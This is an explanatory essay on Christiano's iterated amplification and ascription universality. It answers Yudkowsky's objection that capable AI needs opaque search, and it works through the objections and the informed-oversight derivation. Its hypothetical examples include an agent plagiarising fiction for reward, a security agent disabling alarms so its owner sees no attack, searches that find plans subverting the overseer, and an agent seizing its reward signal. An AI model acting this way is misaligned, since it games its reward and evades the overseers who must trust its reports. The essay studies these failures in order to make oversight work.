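# Ascription universality as a reply to the objection that capable AI needs search

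## Iterated amplification and the objection that capability needs search

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no human can check directly. Paul Christiano developed it in the second half of the 2010s while at OpenAI, where he worked on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their operators want. A person who cannot judge a hard answer alone may be able to judge it with help from many copies of a weaker AI, and the AI can then learn from the team's decisions.

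Critics doubted that such a team could become very capable without running a powerful search that none of its members understood. Search here means generating many candidate plans, programs or answers and keeping those that score well. Christiano later described a property relevant to this doubt, called ascription universality. Roughly, an overseer has this property if it knows everything that the computation it oversees knows, including whatever a search inside that computation has found.

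### One round of amplification

Training a machine-learning system requires a signal of how well it is doing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) distinguish signals that a program can compute, such as who won a game of Go, from signals that a person can give, such as the right label for an image. Neither exists for some tasks, such as their example of designing a city's transit system. Waiting ten years to see how a design turns out is far too slow for training. Trainers could instead use a proxy such as reported satisfaction, but a system that optimises hard for that proxy may learn to manipulate the people reporting their satisfaction.

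Suppose a human expert, H, has to decide which of two transit designs is better. H asks the current model, X, smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. A separate copy of X answers each question. H reads the answers, decides how to weigh cost against reliability, and gives a verdict. This step is called amplification, and H and the copies together form the amplified system. The trainers then teach X to predict the amplified system's verdict from the question alone. This second step, distillation, produces a faster model that directly gives roughly the same answer as the amplified system. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering questions with access to a model M, and describes the loop as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

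In the next round H has better helpers. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H manages unaided. Once X can give those simple answers, H can combine them into slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn, and so on. The teamwork can be inefficient, because even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone, X can still learn from them.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised end of this process. It consists of a person with a question-answering machine that answers exactly as that person would if they too had the machine. Each answer therefore comes from a tree of people, each passing subquestions down to further copies of the tree. Nobody can build HCH, but it describes what the training would approximate if every distillation were faithful. The distilled model does not keep the tree, and Christiano and colleagues point out that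 it may solve a task quite differently from the human decomposition, using shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since splitting a problem into independent pieces is often inefficient. But it also means that the model may behave badly even if the tree behaves well.

"Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts" tests iterated amplification on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The trained model learned almost as fast as a model that saw the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 sample decompositions per task, while direct supervision needed tens of millions of examples. The paper acknowledges that these experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

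One of the toy problems was finding the shortest path through a network of points. The hand-written routine takes a candidate for the next step, draws a second candidate (sometimes at random), compares their distances and keeps the closer one. This small search is harmless because each candidate is a single point and its score is a distance that can be taken at face value. Search becomes worrying when the candidates are programs or plans, whose high scores may hide problems.

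### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote down his doubts in March 2018 and published them as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), with Christiano's replies between his paragraphs. He had pressed Christiano to describe the team before training compresses it. Christiano described a crowd of people who each live for a single day and route messages to one another, none of whom has the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which someone who speaks only English follows written rules to produce fluent Chinese. Yudkowsky adds that this person has no way to make a restaurant order reflect their own taste in food.

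Yudkowsky asks how a team of agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each agent runs for at most one day, starts out with concrete arithmetic, and is bright enough to reach algebra within that day. Hessian-free optimisation trains neural networks using the curvature of the error as well as its slope, but never writes out the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. The technique was already out of use, but Yudkowsky chose it because he wanted something with no everyday metaphor behind it. One can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but no comparable explanation would let a person without calculus use this method in an engineering design, let alone think of it. He expects the agents to end up like an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, carrying out the steps of a program whose purpose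 it can't understand.

Set out as premises, the search-necessity objection runs:

1. Some of the work that people want from a highly capable system depends on concepts that no component agent can grasp in the time it has.
2. If a team of such agents does the work anyway, the understanding lies in the team's overall procedure and in none of its members.
3. A procedure that arrives at new concepts in this way must try many candidate ideas and keep the promising ones. For hard enough work, that search amounts to a general intelligence in its own right.
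4. A member's good intentions govern only what that member understands.
5. So the team either stays weak or runs a powerful search that its members' good intentions do not control.

The third premise is a paraphrase of Yudkowsky, who mostly speaks of agents "running AGI code that they don't understand" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He comes closest to naming search when he imagines a team so large that it implements a genetic algorithm, which breeds candidates and selects those that score highest, in this case on the members' approval. He expects the winner to be something that hacks the members.

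Christiano also answered the obvious counterexample, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo improved by learning to predict the results of its own search and then searching again from that better starting point, much as amplification does. But the rules of Go determine who won, and this outside score kept AlphaGo's training directed at winning, whereas amplification has no outside score. Christiano conceded that amplification cannot do better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He did not think this a strong objection, because he expects that even people who each have little time will eventually converge on good enough answers.

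In the comments under the post, Alex Zhu, who had spent a long time clarifying the proposal with Christiano, gave a version of the argument that ended in the same dilemma. His example was the problem of uploading a human mind and running it at ten thousand times normal speed. Zhu argued that, however the problem is divided, solving it takes something like a year of a competent scientist's reasoning, which builds new knowledge on top of other new knowledge. In HCH, this reasoning would happen on a virtual machine made of "human transistors", and unless the people in the tree know how to make such a machine safe, they must either refuse to run it or run it unsafely. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working a week each, one after another, really could not match one scientist working for a year. Zhu conceded that they probably could, but he thought they could not with ten minutes each,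 because nobody would have time to absorb what the others had found. The concession is useful because it turns part of the dispute into a question about how long each member gets to think.

Christiano thought people could learn to break up a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation without having to act like transistors, and he expected good demonstrations within one to two years. When a reader asked two years later whether they had appeared, Christiano said he didn't think so. There had been reasonable progress on easier problems, but it was much slower than he had hoped.

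Christiano also made a more principled argument, using the example of calculus, which Yudkowsky had raised earlier. He argued that many short-lived people can divide up and manipulate anything that people can write down formally, though they will work slowly because none of them has the intuition that makes it quick. If that is right, the first premise limits the team's capability much less. The argument does not weaken the fourth premise, as Christiano acknowledged in the same comment. People who manipulate a theory's symbols and see that it predicts well still have to ask how they can tell that the theory is only predicting and is not itself an optimiser with its own goals.

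### What Christiano conceded

He accepted the central point. "Even if the agents are aligned, they can implement unaligned optimization," he wrote, and then "we're back to square one." He attributed misalignment to particular optimisation pressures inside a system, and had never based his hopes on good parts adding up to a good whole. The plan is therefore to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation (optimisation for ends that their designers and users would not endorse), combine them in a way that adds capability but no problematic optimisation, and repeat. Amplification works only if agents can be combined in this way.

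One commenter read this as a claim to have already removed the pressure, and called it self-delusion. Christiano replied that removing it was a goal, and named pressures he was still struggling with. People in the tree may optimise deliberately to keep up with less careful rivals, and harmful goal-seeking can arise in human reasoning without anyone intending it.

The condition is hard to meet because the most natural way to make a stuck team more capable is to have it try more candidates, which might introduce the kind of optimisation Christiano wants to keep out.

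### X and only X

Yudkowsky calls a closely related difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose X is "this program solves a Rubik's Cube". Anyone can test for X by running the program, and a training process can reward it. But a program that also modulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals would still pass the test. The user wanted a program optimised for X and nothing else, and no simple score measures that. Yudkowsky thinks this also slows down careful teams, because they have new basic problems to solve before they can start training, while a careless team can just plug in the test for X.

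A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would escape the problem, because its outputs would have only the properties the person's outputs have. Yudkowsky finds this possibility exciting in Christiano's work, but he doubts that a perfect imitation is attainable. It is harder to build a Go program that scholars cannot distinguish from a particular master than one that beats the master, so a perfect imitator of humans would already be an extremely powerful and possibly hostile system. If the imitation is only good enough to fool a human judge, the guarantee does not cover any property Y that a human judge cannot detect.

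Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he did not rely on it. He described the problem slightly differently, saying that training selects the agent only for X, but that selecting hard for X is liable to produce an agent that itself optimises for Y. His answer has two steps.

The first step is informed oversight, in which a smarter agent oversees a weaker one and gets some view into its thinking, for instance because the weaker agent shares its internal weights with a model trained to produce explanations. The overseer should then be able to tell when an action serves an undesirable Y. The second step is worst-case reliability, which means looking for situations in which a given agent is especially likely to do harm, for a proof that it will not, or for enough understanding of its internals to see why it will not. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet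 for great pessimism about either. He also said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

Both steps need an overseer smarter than the agent, and amplification provides one. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Zhu wrote and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes each round as two steps forward and one step back. The newly distilled agent is stronger than its predecessor but much weaker than the amplified team that trains it, so the team can audit its reasoning at random, using a lot of resources, and punish any subversion it finds. However, a stronger team may still be unable to follow the agent's reasoning. The FAQ lists producing comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary cognition as a major open problem, and as the part of the agenda Christiano was then working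 on most.

### Two replies

One reply to the objection that capability needs search is to avoid opaque search by dividing the work into a tree of tasks until the people doing them can follow every step. The second reply, which is the subject here, allows the search but requires the overseer to understand what it finds. This second reply is put together from several texts from 2018 and 2019, and the connections between them are partly a reader's reconstruction. Christiano did not publish it as a single answer to Yudkowsky.

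The first piece is a comment by Christiano under Yudkowsky's critique. Humans sometimes solve a problem by a flash of insight that nobody can break into steps. A team can replace the insight with brute force by sampling many proposals and testing each one. Christiano admits that this search is a powerful optimisation and may produce a proposal that attacks the testing process. But the team that evaluates a proposal can be much larger than the search that produced it, so the approach depends on whether the evaluation is secure. He makes the same argument about a theory that predicts well but that nobody understands. Such a theory might contain a hostile optimiser, but that optimiser "has to actually think thoughts", including thoughts about how to subvert the system. If a team can divide up the work of understanding those thoughts, it can catch them.

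This seems to start a regress, since understanding a clever optimiser may itself require search. It seems to Christiano that the overseer needs only the kinds of search that the optimiser does internally to make sense of the world, and that these are easier than the search that found the optimiser, so each step needs easier search than the last and the regress ends. This assumes that following a line of thought is not much harder than having it, which a critic who accepts Yudkowsky's fourth premise has little reason to grant. Another commenter objected that the scheme only passes the alignment problem to whoever decides how the small pieces fit together. Christiano agreed that his approach only reduces the problem of finding a good solution to the problem of securely evaluating one.

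In a 2018 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano explained why an overseer should not simply reject every proposal they cannot follow. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an inscrutable argument about physics. If the overseer rejects it, they permanently give up a large space of things the AI could do. A developer who always does this will not stay competitive, meaning nearly as capable and as cheap as one who takes no such precautions. The overseer could instead approve the design and see whether the results are good, but this in time rewards an agent for results that merely look good.

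Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) names the missing ability "ascription universality" and gives it a first definition. It also explains why the overseer cannot treat a program found by search as noise. If the search kept the program because it predicted past data well, that is a reason to believe its next predictions, and an overseer who cannot work out what the program implies lacks information that the program contains. Christiano wrote that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal.

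## What ascription universality requires

The definition compares the beliefs of two systems, A and C. A is a question-answering system, such as HCH, that might serve as an overseer. C can be any computation, such as a chess program, a neural network, or a search over a million candidate plans together with the plan it selects. To define what it means for A to know everything C knows, Christiano has to specify what each believes and when one set of beliefs is better informed than another.

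### What A believes and what C believes

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano determines what A believes by asking it questions in a fixed language, such as English with compound terms of any length. If someone asks A whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and A answers "probably", then that is A's belief about twin primes. This method would miss the beliefs of someone who speaks only Spanish, or who lies. Christiano accepts the limitation because people can use an overseer only through the answers it gives, so an overseer gets no credit for anything it has worked out but does not report.

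Asking C what it believes is not enough, because C may be unable to answer or may answer falsely. Christiano instead considers a range of procedures, called ascriptions, for assigning beliefs to a computation. One gives C questions in some encoding and either takes the answers at face value or works out which beliefs would explain them. Another assumes C has a goal and infers what it must believe for its choices to make sense. For example, if a chess program is trying to win, its moves may imply that it believes a certain line of play favours Black, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is one turn's worth of progress).

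Another method is to look at how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 when given the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number had been composite. Then C in some sense knows that 113327 is prime. But nothing could have made 113327 composite, so it is hard to say what "would have" means here. Christiano is not sure that anyone can make this method precise.

An ascription can also cover a single part of C, or C in a single situation. If a system answers differently in English and in Spanish, two ascriptions can assign it two sets of beliefs. If one part of a program optimises how data is laid out in memory, an ascription can assign that part beliefs about how the program will use the data. This is how the definition applies to the search-necessity objection. A hostile planner inside a team's procedure is a part of C, and if it has worked out how to get past the overseer,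 some ascription should assign it that knowledge.

These procedures only define how much A has to know, so nobody has to run them on a real program. Christiano does not try to pick the correct one, and he doubts that even the question of what a human "really" believes has a unique answer. A must compete with every reasonable ascription, including some odd ones. For example, one could interpret the chess program as trying to win and ascribe beliefs about chess to it, or interpret it as trying to look like a human player and ascribe beliefs about people to it. Crediting C with too much is the safer mistake, because it can only raise the standard that A has to meet.

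### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Even if A knows everything C knows and more, some of A's beliefs can be further from the truth than C's. Being more accurate on every question is therefore too strict a test of whether A is better informed. Suppose a fair die lands on two, and A and C both start by giving a probability of one half to "three or less", which is true. A then learns that the number is even. Of the remaining possibilities (two, four and six), only two is three or less, so A's probability falls to one third. A now knows more than C but is further from the truth on this question. Christiano expects almost any update on a true fact to move some beliefs the wrong way like this. He would rather compare knowledge than accuracy, but he has no definition of knowledge or justified belief to work with.

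He therefore compares A and C from the viewpoint of an observer. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the observer's expectations, so 𝔼[X] is the value that the observer expects, on average, for an uncertain quantity X. If X is 1 when some statement is true and 0 when it is false, 𝔼[X] is the probability that the observer gives to the statement. In the same way, 𝔼¹ stands for A's expectations and 𝔼² for the expectations that an ascription assigns to C. From the observer's viewpoint, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if this equation holds whenever X is a bounded quantity and Φ is a property that counts as "nice":

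𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The vertical bar means "given", and Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a piece of information about what A and C believe, such as "A puts X near 0.3 and C puts it near 0.8". The left side is the value the observer expects for X after learning this, and the right side is the value the observer then expects A's estimate to have. In this example the right side is about 0.3, so the observer must also expect X to be about 0.3, despite C's estimate of 0.8. Because the equation has to hold for every Φ, nothing the observer could learn about C's beliefs would improve on A's estimate.

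"Bounded" means that X cannot take arbitrarily large values. "Nice" means something like simple to define and open in the product topology, where each set of beliefs is an infinite table with one number for each quantity. Adam Shimi, who wrote an explanation of the definition with feedback from Christiano, works out that this roughly limits Φ to facts about finitely many entries in the tables. For instance, the observer may learn that A's estimate is between 0.29 and 0.31, but not that it is exactly 0.3.

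Self-reference is one reason for such restrictions. Let X be 1 if A's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Whatever A answers is then wrong, so no overseer could satisfy the equation for this X. This happens because X jumps at one half. If X is instead one minus A's estimate, A can answer one half and be right. Christiano calls continuity the minimum plausible condition for avoiding such paradoxes. He is not sure that his equation is exactly the right one.

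### An example with two coins

Someone tosses two fair coins, and X is 1 if both land heads and 0 otherwise. A sees the first coin, C sees the second, and the observer sees neither. If A sees heads, it reports ½, because the other coin is as likely to be heads as tails. If it sees tails, it reports 0. C does the same with its own coin.

Taken alone, A is completely trustworthy, and an observer who hears only that A reports ½ should expect ½ too. But if the observer learns that A and C both report ½, each report reveals a head, so X is certainly 1. The left side of the equation is then 1 and the right side is ½, so A does not dominate C. For the same reason, C does not dominate A. If A instead sees both coins, its estimate always equals X, so the two sides agree whatever the observer learns, and A dominates C.

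| What A sees | What the observer learns | Observer's expectation of X | Observer's expectation of A's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin only | A reports ½ | ½ | ½ |
| First coin only | A and C both report ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Both coins | C reports ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Both coins | A reports 1 and C reports ½ | 1 | 1 |

When A sees one coin, C is no more accurate than A, and neither knows the value of X. A still fails to dominate C because C has information that would change A's answer. Similarly, an overseer can be better than an AI at nearly everything and still not dominate it, if a search inside the AI has found one relevant fact that the overseer lacks.

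Dominance also depends on how a computation reaches its beliefs. Christiano points out that two computations can produce identical beliefs while the observer trusts only one of them, because one works out the result and the other has it hard-coded. If the second coin lands heads, a program that looks at it and a program that always prints "heads" give the same output, but the observer can learn about the coin only from the program that looks.

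### A family of overseers

No single A can dominate every computation, because there are computations with arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines the property for a family of overseers, written A[C], in which the overseer can vary with the computation C. The family is ascription universal, from the viewpoint 𝔼 and in a given language, if for every C the answers of A[C] dominate the beliefs that any reasonable ascription assigns to C. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger (2019) treats the property as a form of honesty, in which a system's explicit beliefs contain as much information as the beliefs ascribed to it in any other way. Christiano's definition instead compares an overseer with another computation.

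In the idealised version, optimisation is perfect and A[C] depends only on how complex C is, so one overseer serves for all computations of the same complexity. One candidate overseer is a debate in which two perfect AI debaters argue before a human judge, with the number of rounds determined by C's complexity. Another is max-HCH, a variant of HCH with access to perfect optimisation. Christiano also describes a scheme in which HCH implements two functions, Info and Answer. Given a question Q, a perfect optimiser finds the string of advice a that scores highest on Info(a, Q), and the system outputs Answer(Q, a). The advice may be about as long as a description of C.

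These overseers all use search. In each, a perfect optimiser supplies what the humans could not think of, and the humans judge it. Christiano does not think any of them would be universal if the humans had to respond to arbitrarily complex inputs, because such inputs are likely to make people behave badly. He imagines restricting each person to a range of inputs small enough to handle sensibly but rich enough for the whole team to be universal. He suspects even this would need extra security measures.

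The practical version replaces the perfect optimiser with a bounded one and gives A[C] access to C itself as a hint. If C is the process that trains a neural network, debaters could share weights and activations with the network throughout training and refer to individual examples in its training data. HCH could instead use interpretability techniques to extract information about what happens inside the network. Christiano does not expect a practical version to be universal unless the corresponding idealised version is. There are then two questions, whether a procedure would be universal with perfect optimisation and whether shared weights or interpretability can do what the perfect optimiser did. He thought none of his practical candidates was plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

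He also wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. His model for this is the universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown. When a commenter asked how much simpler than A the computation had to be, he gave two targets. For some constant k greater than 1, max-HCH with budget kn should dominate max-HCH with budget n, and HCH with advice and budget kn should dominate HCH with budget n and no advice.

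If k were 2, overseeing a computation with a budget of a million would require two million, and overseeing that overseer would require four million. If the overseer's budget instead grew with the square of the computation's budget, the first overseer would already need a trillion, and no developer who used it could stay competitive. Christiano has not proved that either target is attainable.

### Why he accepts a subjective condition

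The observer's beliefs decide whether A dominates C, so a family can be universal without always being better informed than C. Christiano accepts this because a program can contain a lucky guess. Suppose one short program answers yes to a hard mathematical question and another answers no. One of them is right, but an overseer cannot match both. He grants that C will sometimes trick A by being "epistemically lucky", making an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true.

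His defence is that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen. If C forms a plan to trick A[C] and the condition holds, the observer does not expect the plan to succeed. That removes one reason for worry, though bad things may still happen and people should keep looking for other reasons to expect them.

Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer who also writes on decision theory, asked what "expect" means here and whether it just means a probability above one half. Christiano replied that the condition is much stronger than a fixed probability of failure. If C is doing something that A cannot detect, the observer does not see this as evidence that anything bad is about to happen. In his example, C proposes a computer design with a back door for an attacker. If the back door will work, A[C] knows about it.

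Shimi at first took the argument to mean that risks don't matter as long as people can't see them, and he rejected that outright. Hubinger pointed out that the condition covers any finite information people might obtain about the beliefs of A[C] and C. If the condition holds, no research into those beliefs would uncover a danger that A[C] had missed. Shimi found this much better but was still unsure that it was enough. Hubinger's point does mean that an observer can't satisfy the condition, though it is subjective, simply by not looking.

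Among enough computations, one will by chance be able to trick A, and a powerful search could find it. Christiano responds by treating the whole process, including the selection, as C. If a search goes through a billion plans and keeps one because it gets past A, a universal overseer has to know what that history implies about the plan.

### Facts that only the observer knows

Dai found a problem with the equation itself. Suppose X is a random number that the observer has thought of, say 7. The observer knows this regardless of what A and C believe, so the left side is always 7. A has no way to know the number, so the right side is something else, and A fails whatever C is. To pass, A would have to know every fact that the observer knows, which has nothing to do with overseeing C.

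He suggested a weaker condition:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Once the observer has heard A's estimate of X, further information about A's and C's beliefs must not change the observer's own estimate of X. The private number is then harmless, because the observer's estimate is 7 with or without that information.

Christiano agreed that a definition without the original requirement would be welcome, but replied that this one does not avoid it. His counterexample uses two hard-to-estimate quantities, Z[0] and Z[1], which A and C know but the observer does not. The observer knows a bit Y, which A does not know. X is Z[Y], so Y determines which of the two quantities X equals.

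For example, suppose Z[0] is 1 and Z[1] is 0, but the observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The observer knows that Y is 0, so X is Z[0]. A cannot tell which quantity X equals, so it reports ½. From this report alone, the observer can infer that the two quantities differ but not which one is 1, so the observer's expectation of X is also ½. If the observer then learns that A believes Z[0] is 1, that expectation rises to 1. Dai's condition therefore fails, even though A knows everything that C knows.

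*Towards formalizing universality* accepts that whether a system is universal depends on whose beliefs are used to assess it. A debate that Christiano judges may be universal from his own viewpoint, but a debate that Alice judges can be universal from his viewpoint only if he believes that she knows everything he knows. Similarly, engineers at Google might correctly conclude, given their own beliefs, that an AI serves its users well, while the users disagree because they hold different beliefs. Christiano does not find this alarming, since it is true of any product that a company builds with good intentions.

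Judging universality from an observer's viewpoint causes more trouble when combined with Christiano's plan to restrict what each person in HCH sees. People have knowledge and skills that they can use only when they see a problem at length. If the restriction cuts these off, HCH no longer knows everything an ordinary observer knows, so it is not universal from that observer's viewpoint. One would have to judge it from a viewpoint that lacks the same knowledge. Dai objected that people should by default not trust a viewpoint poorer than their own, and that Christiano had given no reason why they should.

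Christiano answered with an example. Suppose someone convinces you that you would expect an AI to produce good outcomes if you didn't know much chemistry. He thinks you should be pretty happy with that. The AI might cause a disaster that any chemist could have predicted, but overall you should not expect a safety problem.

This is reasonable if C contains no search for plans that get past A, but weaker if it does. To an observer who knows no chemistry, a chemical fact presented without supporting evidence looks like a guess, so A may ignore it and still count as universal from that observer's viewpoint. A search that rewards getting past A could find a plan that relies on such a fact. Christiano didn't claim to have settled the matter. He called the whole difficulty an artefact of a deficient definition, and expected the definition to change before anyone had a system it applied to.

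### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to an earlier step. He wrote that ascribing beliefs to C amounts to deducing an agent's beliefs from its outputs. He had already co-written *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which argues that nobody can in general deduce an agent's preferences from its outputs, even with a rule that favours simpler explanations. For example, a chess player who gives away a queen may have misjudged the position while trying to win, or judged it correctly while trying to lose. Armstrong concluded that when an agent is not perfectly rational, the interpreter has to specify how it is irrational, and so prescribes the agent's beliefs instead of discovering them.

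*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that the problem remains even for an agent that makes no mistakes. The paper assumes that an AI always chooses what its internal model of the world rates best, that observers can measure what it is trying to achieve, and that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where they have watched it.

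Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Doctors consider using it for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that the AI might have, which agree on everything observable in the original setting. For the new patients, one model gives treatment 1 an 80% chance of a good outcome and treatment 0 a 20% chance, while the other gives treatment 1 a 40% chance and treatment 0 an 80% chance. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has, or therefore which treatment it will choose for these patients.

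Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out some of an AI's decisions in a new setting. If observers know only that some part of the environment has changed, but not how, they cannot rule out any. They also cannot tell from behaviour whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair, meaning that changing a person's sex or race would make no difference to the expected result. And if they assume nothing about how the AI's real goal relates to the one they measure, they can infer nothing about its choices in a new setting, which is close to Armstrong's point.

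These results count heavily against any scheme that needs to recover an AI's true beliefs from its behaviour, but less against universality, because its definition does not need one correct answer. Christiano told another reader that he was not assuming any fact of the matter about what a system believes, and that the only question was which ascriptions are reasonable. So A would have to dominate both of the medical AI's possible models.

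Ascriptions may also draw on what happens inside C. If one of them identified the model that drives the medical AI, it would reveal which treatment the AI will prescribe, and A would have to know that too. But Armstrong's objection still holds in part, because somebody has to decide which ascriptions count. If none of the permitted ones assigns C the beliefs that guide it, A can satisfy the definition without knowing those beliefs.

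### What makes an ascription reasonable

Christiano's guideline is that the ascription must not do the "hard work" itself. Beyond that, he relies on examples, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

Silly ascriptions do no harm. A commenter asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, or whether a program that converts images from GIF to JPEG has a belief about which format is better. Christiano was happy to say they do, and even that the addition algorithm has beliefs about what pleases God. If an ascription assigns C the same arbitrary beliefs whatever happens, an observer gains no information by learning them, so they make C no harder to dominate. C is hard to dominate only because it can do work that makes its beliefs accurate.

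Any sensible reading of "reasonable" excludes an ascription that itself supplies the knowledge it attributes to C. In the two-coin example, let C be an empty program, and suppose the ascription assigns C a correct belief about the second coin by reading the coin directly. An overseer that sees only the first coin then fails to dominate C, even though C does nothing.

Other cases are harder to sort. If a program stores the axioms of arithmetic, it seems fair to credit it with an obvious consequence of two of them. Crediting it with every consequence would require A to know every theorem provable from the axioms. Somewhere between these extremes, the ascription starts to supply most of the reasoning instead of the program, and Christiano has no rule for where. A rule that is too strict might leave out what a hostile planner inside C has worked out, and one that is too generous would make universality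 impossible for any overseer.

Shimi draws an analogy with the novelist and critic Umberto Eco's view that any interpretation of a text is acceptable unless the text refutes it. Similarly, a reasonable ascription should be consistent with the computation, help explain it, and not credit it with more than it justifies. He offers this as an intuition, not a definition, and the last condition contains the original problem. In *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021), Maggie Hayes later restated the property without the word "belief".

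Shimi thinks people should read Christiano as posing a problem, not as offering a finished solution. He calls universality an "open theory problem", in which the task is to find a concept that captures a set of intuitions. Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which had an exact statement long before anyone proved it, universality still needs one. Christiano's choice of name supports this reading. He kept the awkward phrase "ascription universality" partly to mark the definition as preliminary and partly to save better names for the better definitions he hoped would follow.

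On this reading, the objections from Dai and Armstrong are reasons to look for a better definition and do not show that the idea is mistaken. But the reading also limits how well universality can answer Yudkowsky. He doubted that a team could keep control of a search that none of its members understands, and a definition that leaves a central term open cannot prove him wrong. Until there is a better definition, anyone who uses this one has to argue from particular computations, preferably ones where there is little dispute about what C knows.

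## What a universal overseer would guarantee: a rewarded agent and an explicit planner

If an AI system copies a story out of a book, most people would agree that it knows the story is not original. Christiano used cases like this to explain informed oversight, the problem of making an overseer know whatever the overseen agent knows about how good its action is. Trainers who reward an agent for good actions need to solve this problem. A short derivation shows that they can trust the rewards if the overseer is ascription universal.

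### A copied story and a defended network

Suppose trainers reward an agent for writing original fiction, and it copies a story from an obscure book. An overseer who has never read the book sees an excellent story and gives a high reward. The overseer may be a better critic than the agent and have far more computing power. But the agent already knows which book it used, while the overseer might have to search every book in existence to discover the plagiarism.

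If the agent consults an external memory while it works, the overseer can check what it looked at. But if the network memorised the text during training, there is no record of a lookup, and Christiano thought overseers would need new techniques to extract the information.

Wei Dai asked for an example with more at stake than original art, and Christiano pointed him to an agent that defends a computer system. The owner gives the agent a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack, so it searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude that nothing happened. It could protect the system or disable whatever would have revealed the attack. Even an owner who sees every bit that crosses the network may miss this, because a harmless-looking sequence of bits can do a lot of damage. This is a practical case of Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem, with "no alarm went off" as X.

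The overseer needs to know only what the agent knows, not everything about how the agent works. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running a regression is much easier than choosing the line by hand, but he thinks the regression probably knows nothing that its user doesn't.

### From dominance to agreement

Let U(a) be how good an action a really is, by the observer's standards. The overseer, A, cannot measure U(a) directly, so it gives the agent its own expectation as a reward:

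r(a) = 𝔼ᴬ[U(a)]

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarises Christiano's argument from here in a few steps. Suppose the agent chooses a1 when it could have chosen a2. If it always takes the action with the higher reward, then r(a1) > r(a2), leaving ties aside. Let Φ stand for this fact plus anything else the observer has learned about what the overseer and the agent believe. Dominance then gives two equations:

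𝔼[U(a1) | Φ] = 𝔼[r(a1) | Φ]

𝔼[U(a2) | Φ] = 𝔼[r(a2) | Φ]

Since Φ includes the fact that r(a1) is larger than r(a2), the right side of the first equation is larger than the right side of the second. The left sides must be in the same order:

𝔼[U(a1) | Φ] > 𝔼[U(a2) | Φ]

So the observer also expects a1 to be the better action, and nothing they could learn about the agent's beliefs would change that. Christiano's definition permits the comparison r(a1) > r(a2) as information because it concerns only two of the overseer's estimates and does not fix either exactly.

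Suppose an observer values an original story at 6 and a stolen one at 1. An overseer who does not recognise the stolen story gives it 9 for its prose, so the agent steals. If the observer then learns that the agent believes the story came from a book, the observer's estimate drops to 1 while the overseer's stays at 9. The first equation fails, so this overseer does not dominate the agent. A universal overseer would have known what the agent knew and given the stolen story 1, so the agent would have done better to write its own.

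Arbital's article *Informed oversight* says that the reward should be an "efficient" estimate of utility relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent cannot predict how the estimate is wrong. As far as the agent can tell, maximising the reward is then the same as maximising utility. If the agent can predict that the overseer overrates ghost stories, the two goals differ, and it will write ghost stories to get a higher reward.

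In the comments under *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considered this kind of exploitation, in which an agent proposes a design that takes advantage of a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as too much optimism about some kinds of activity. He replied that a universal overseer would know about the flaw, so if it still reasoned that way, it would in some sense be endorsing the result. This is less comforting than his answer about a hidden back door, which the overseer would detect, because it relies on the overseer to correct a known bias when setting rewards.

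### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is simple because the assumptions do most of the work:

- The overseer dominates this particular agent, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For a network that has memorised a book, somebody has to decide whether "this passage comes from that book" is among its beliefs.
- The overseer knows what the observer values. Otherwise Dai's problem of the private number returns, for instance if the observer privately dislikes ghost stories.
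- U is bounded, and the overseer can express questions about it in the language in which it gives its answers.
- The reward that reaches the agent really is the overseer's expectation. A bug in the code would break this, and so would an agent that gained control of the reward signal.
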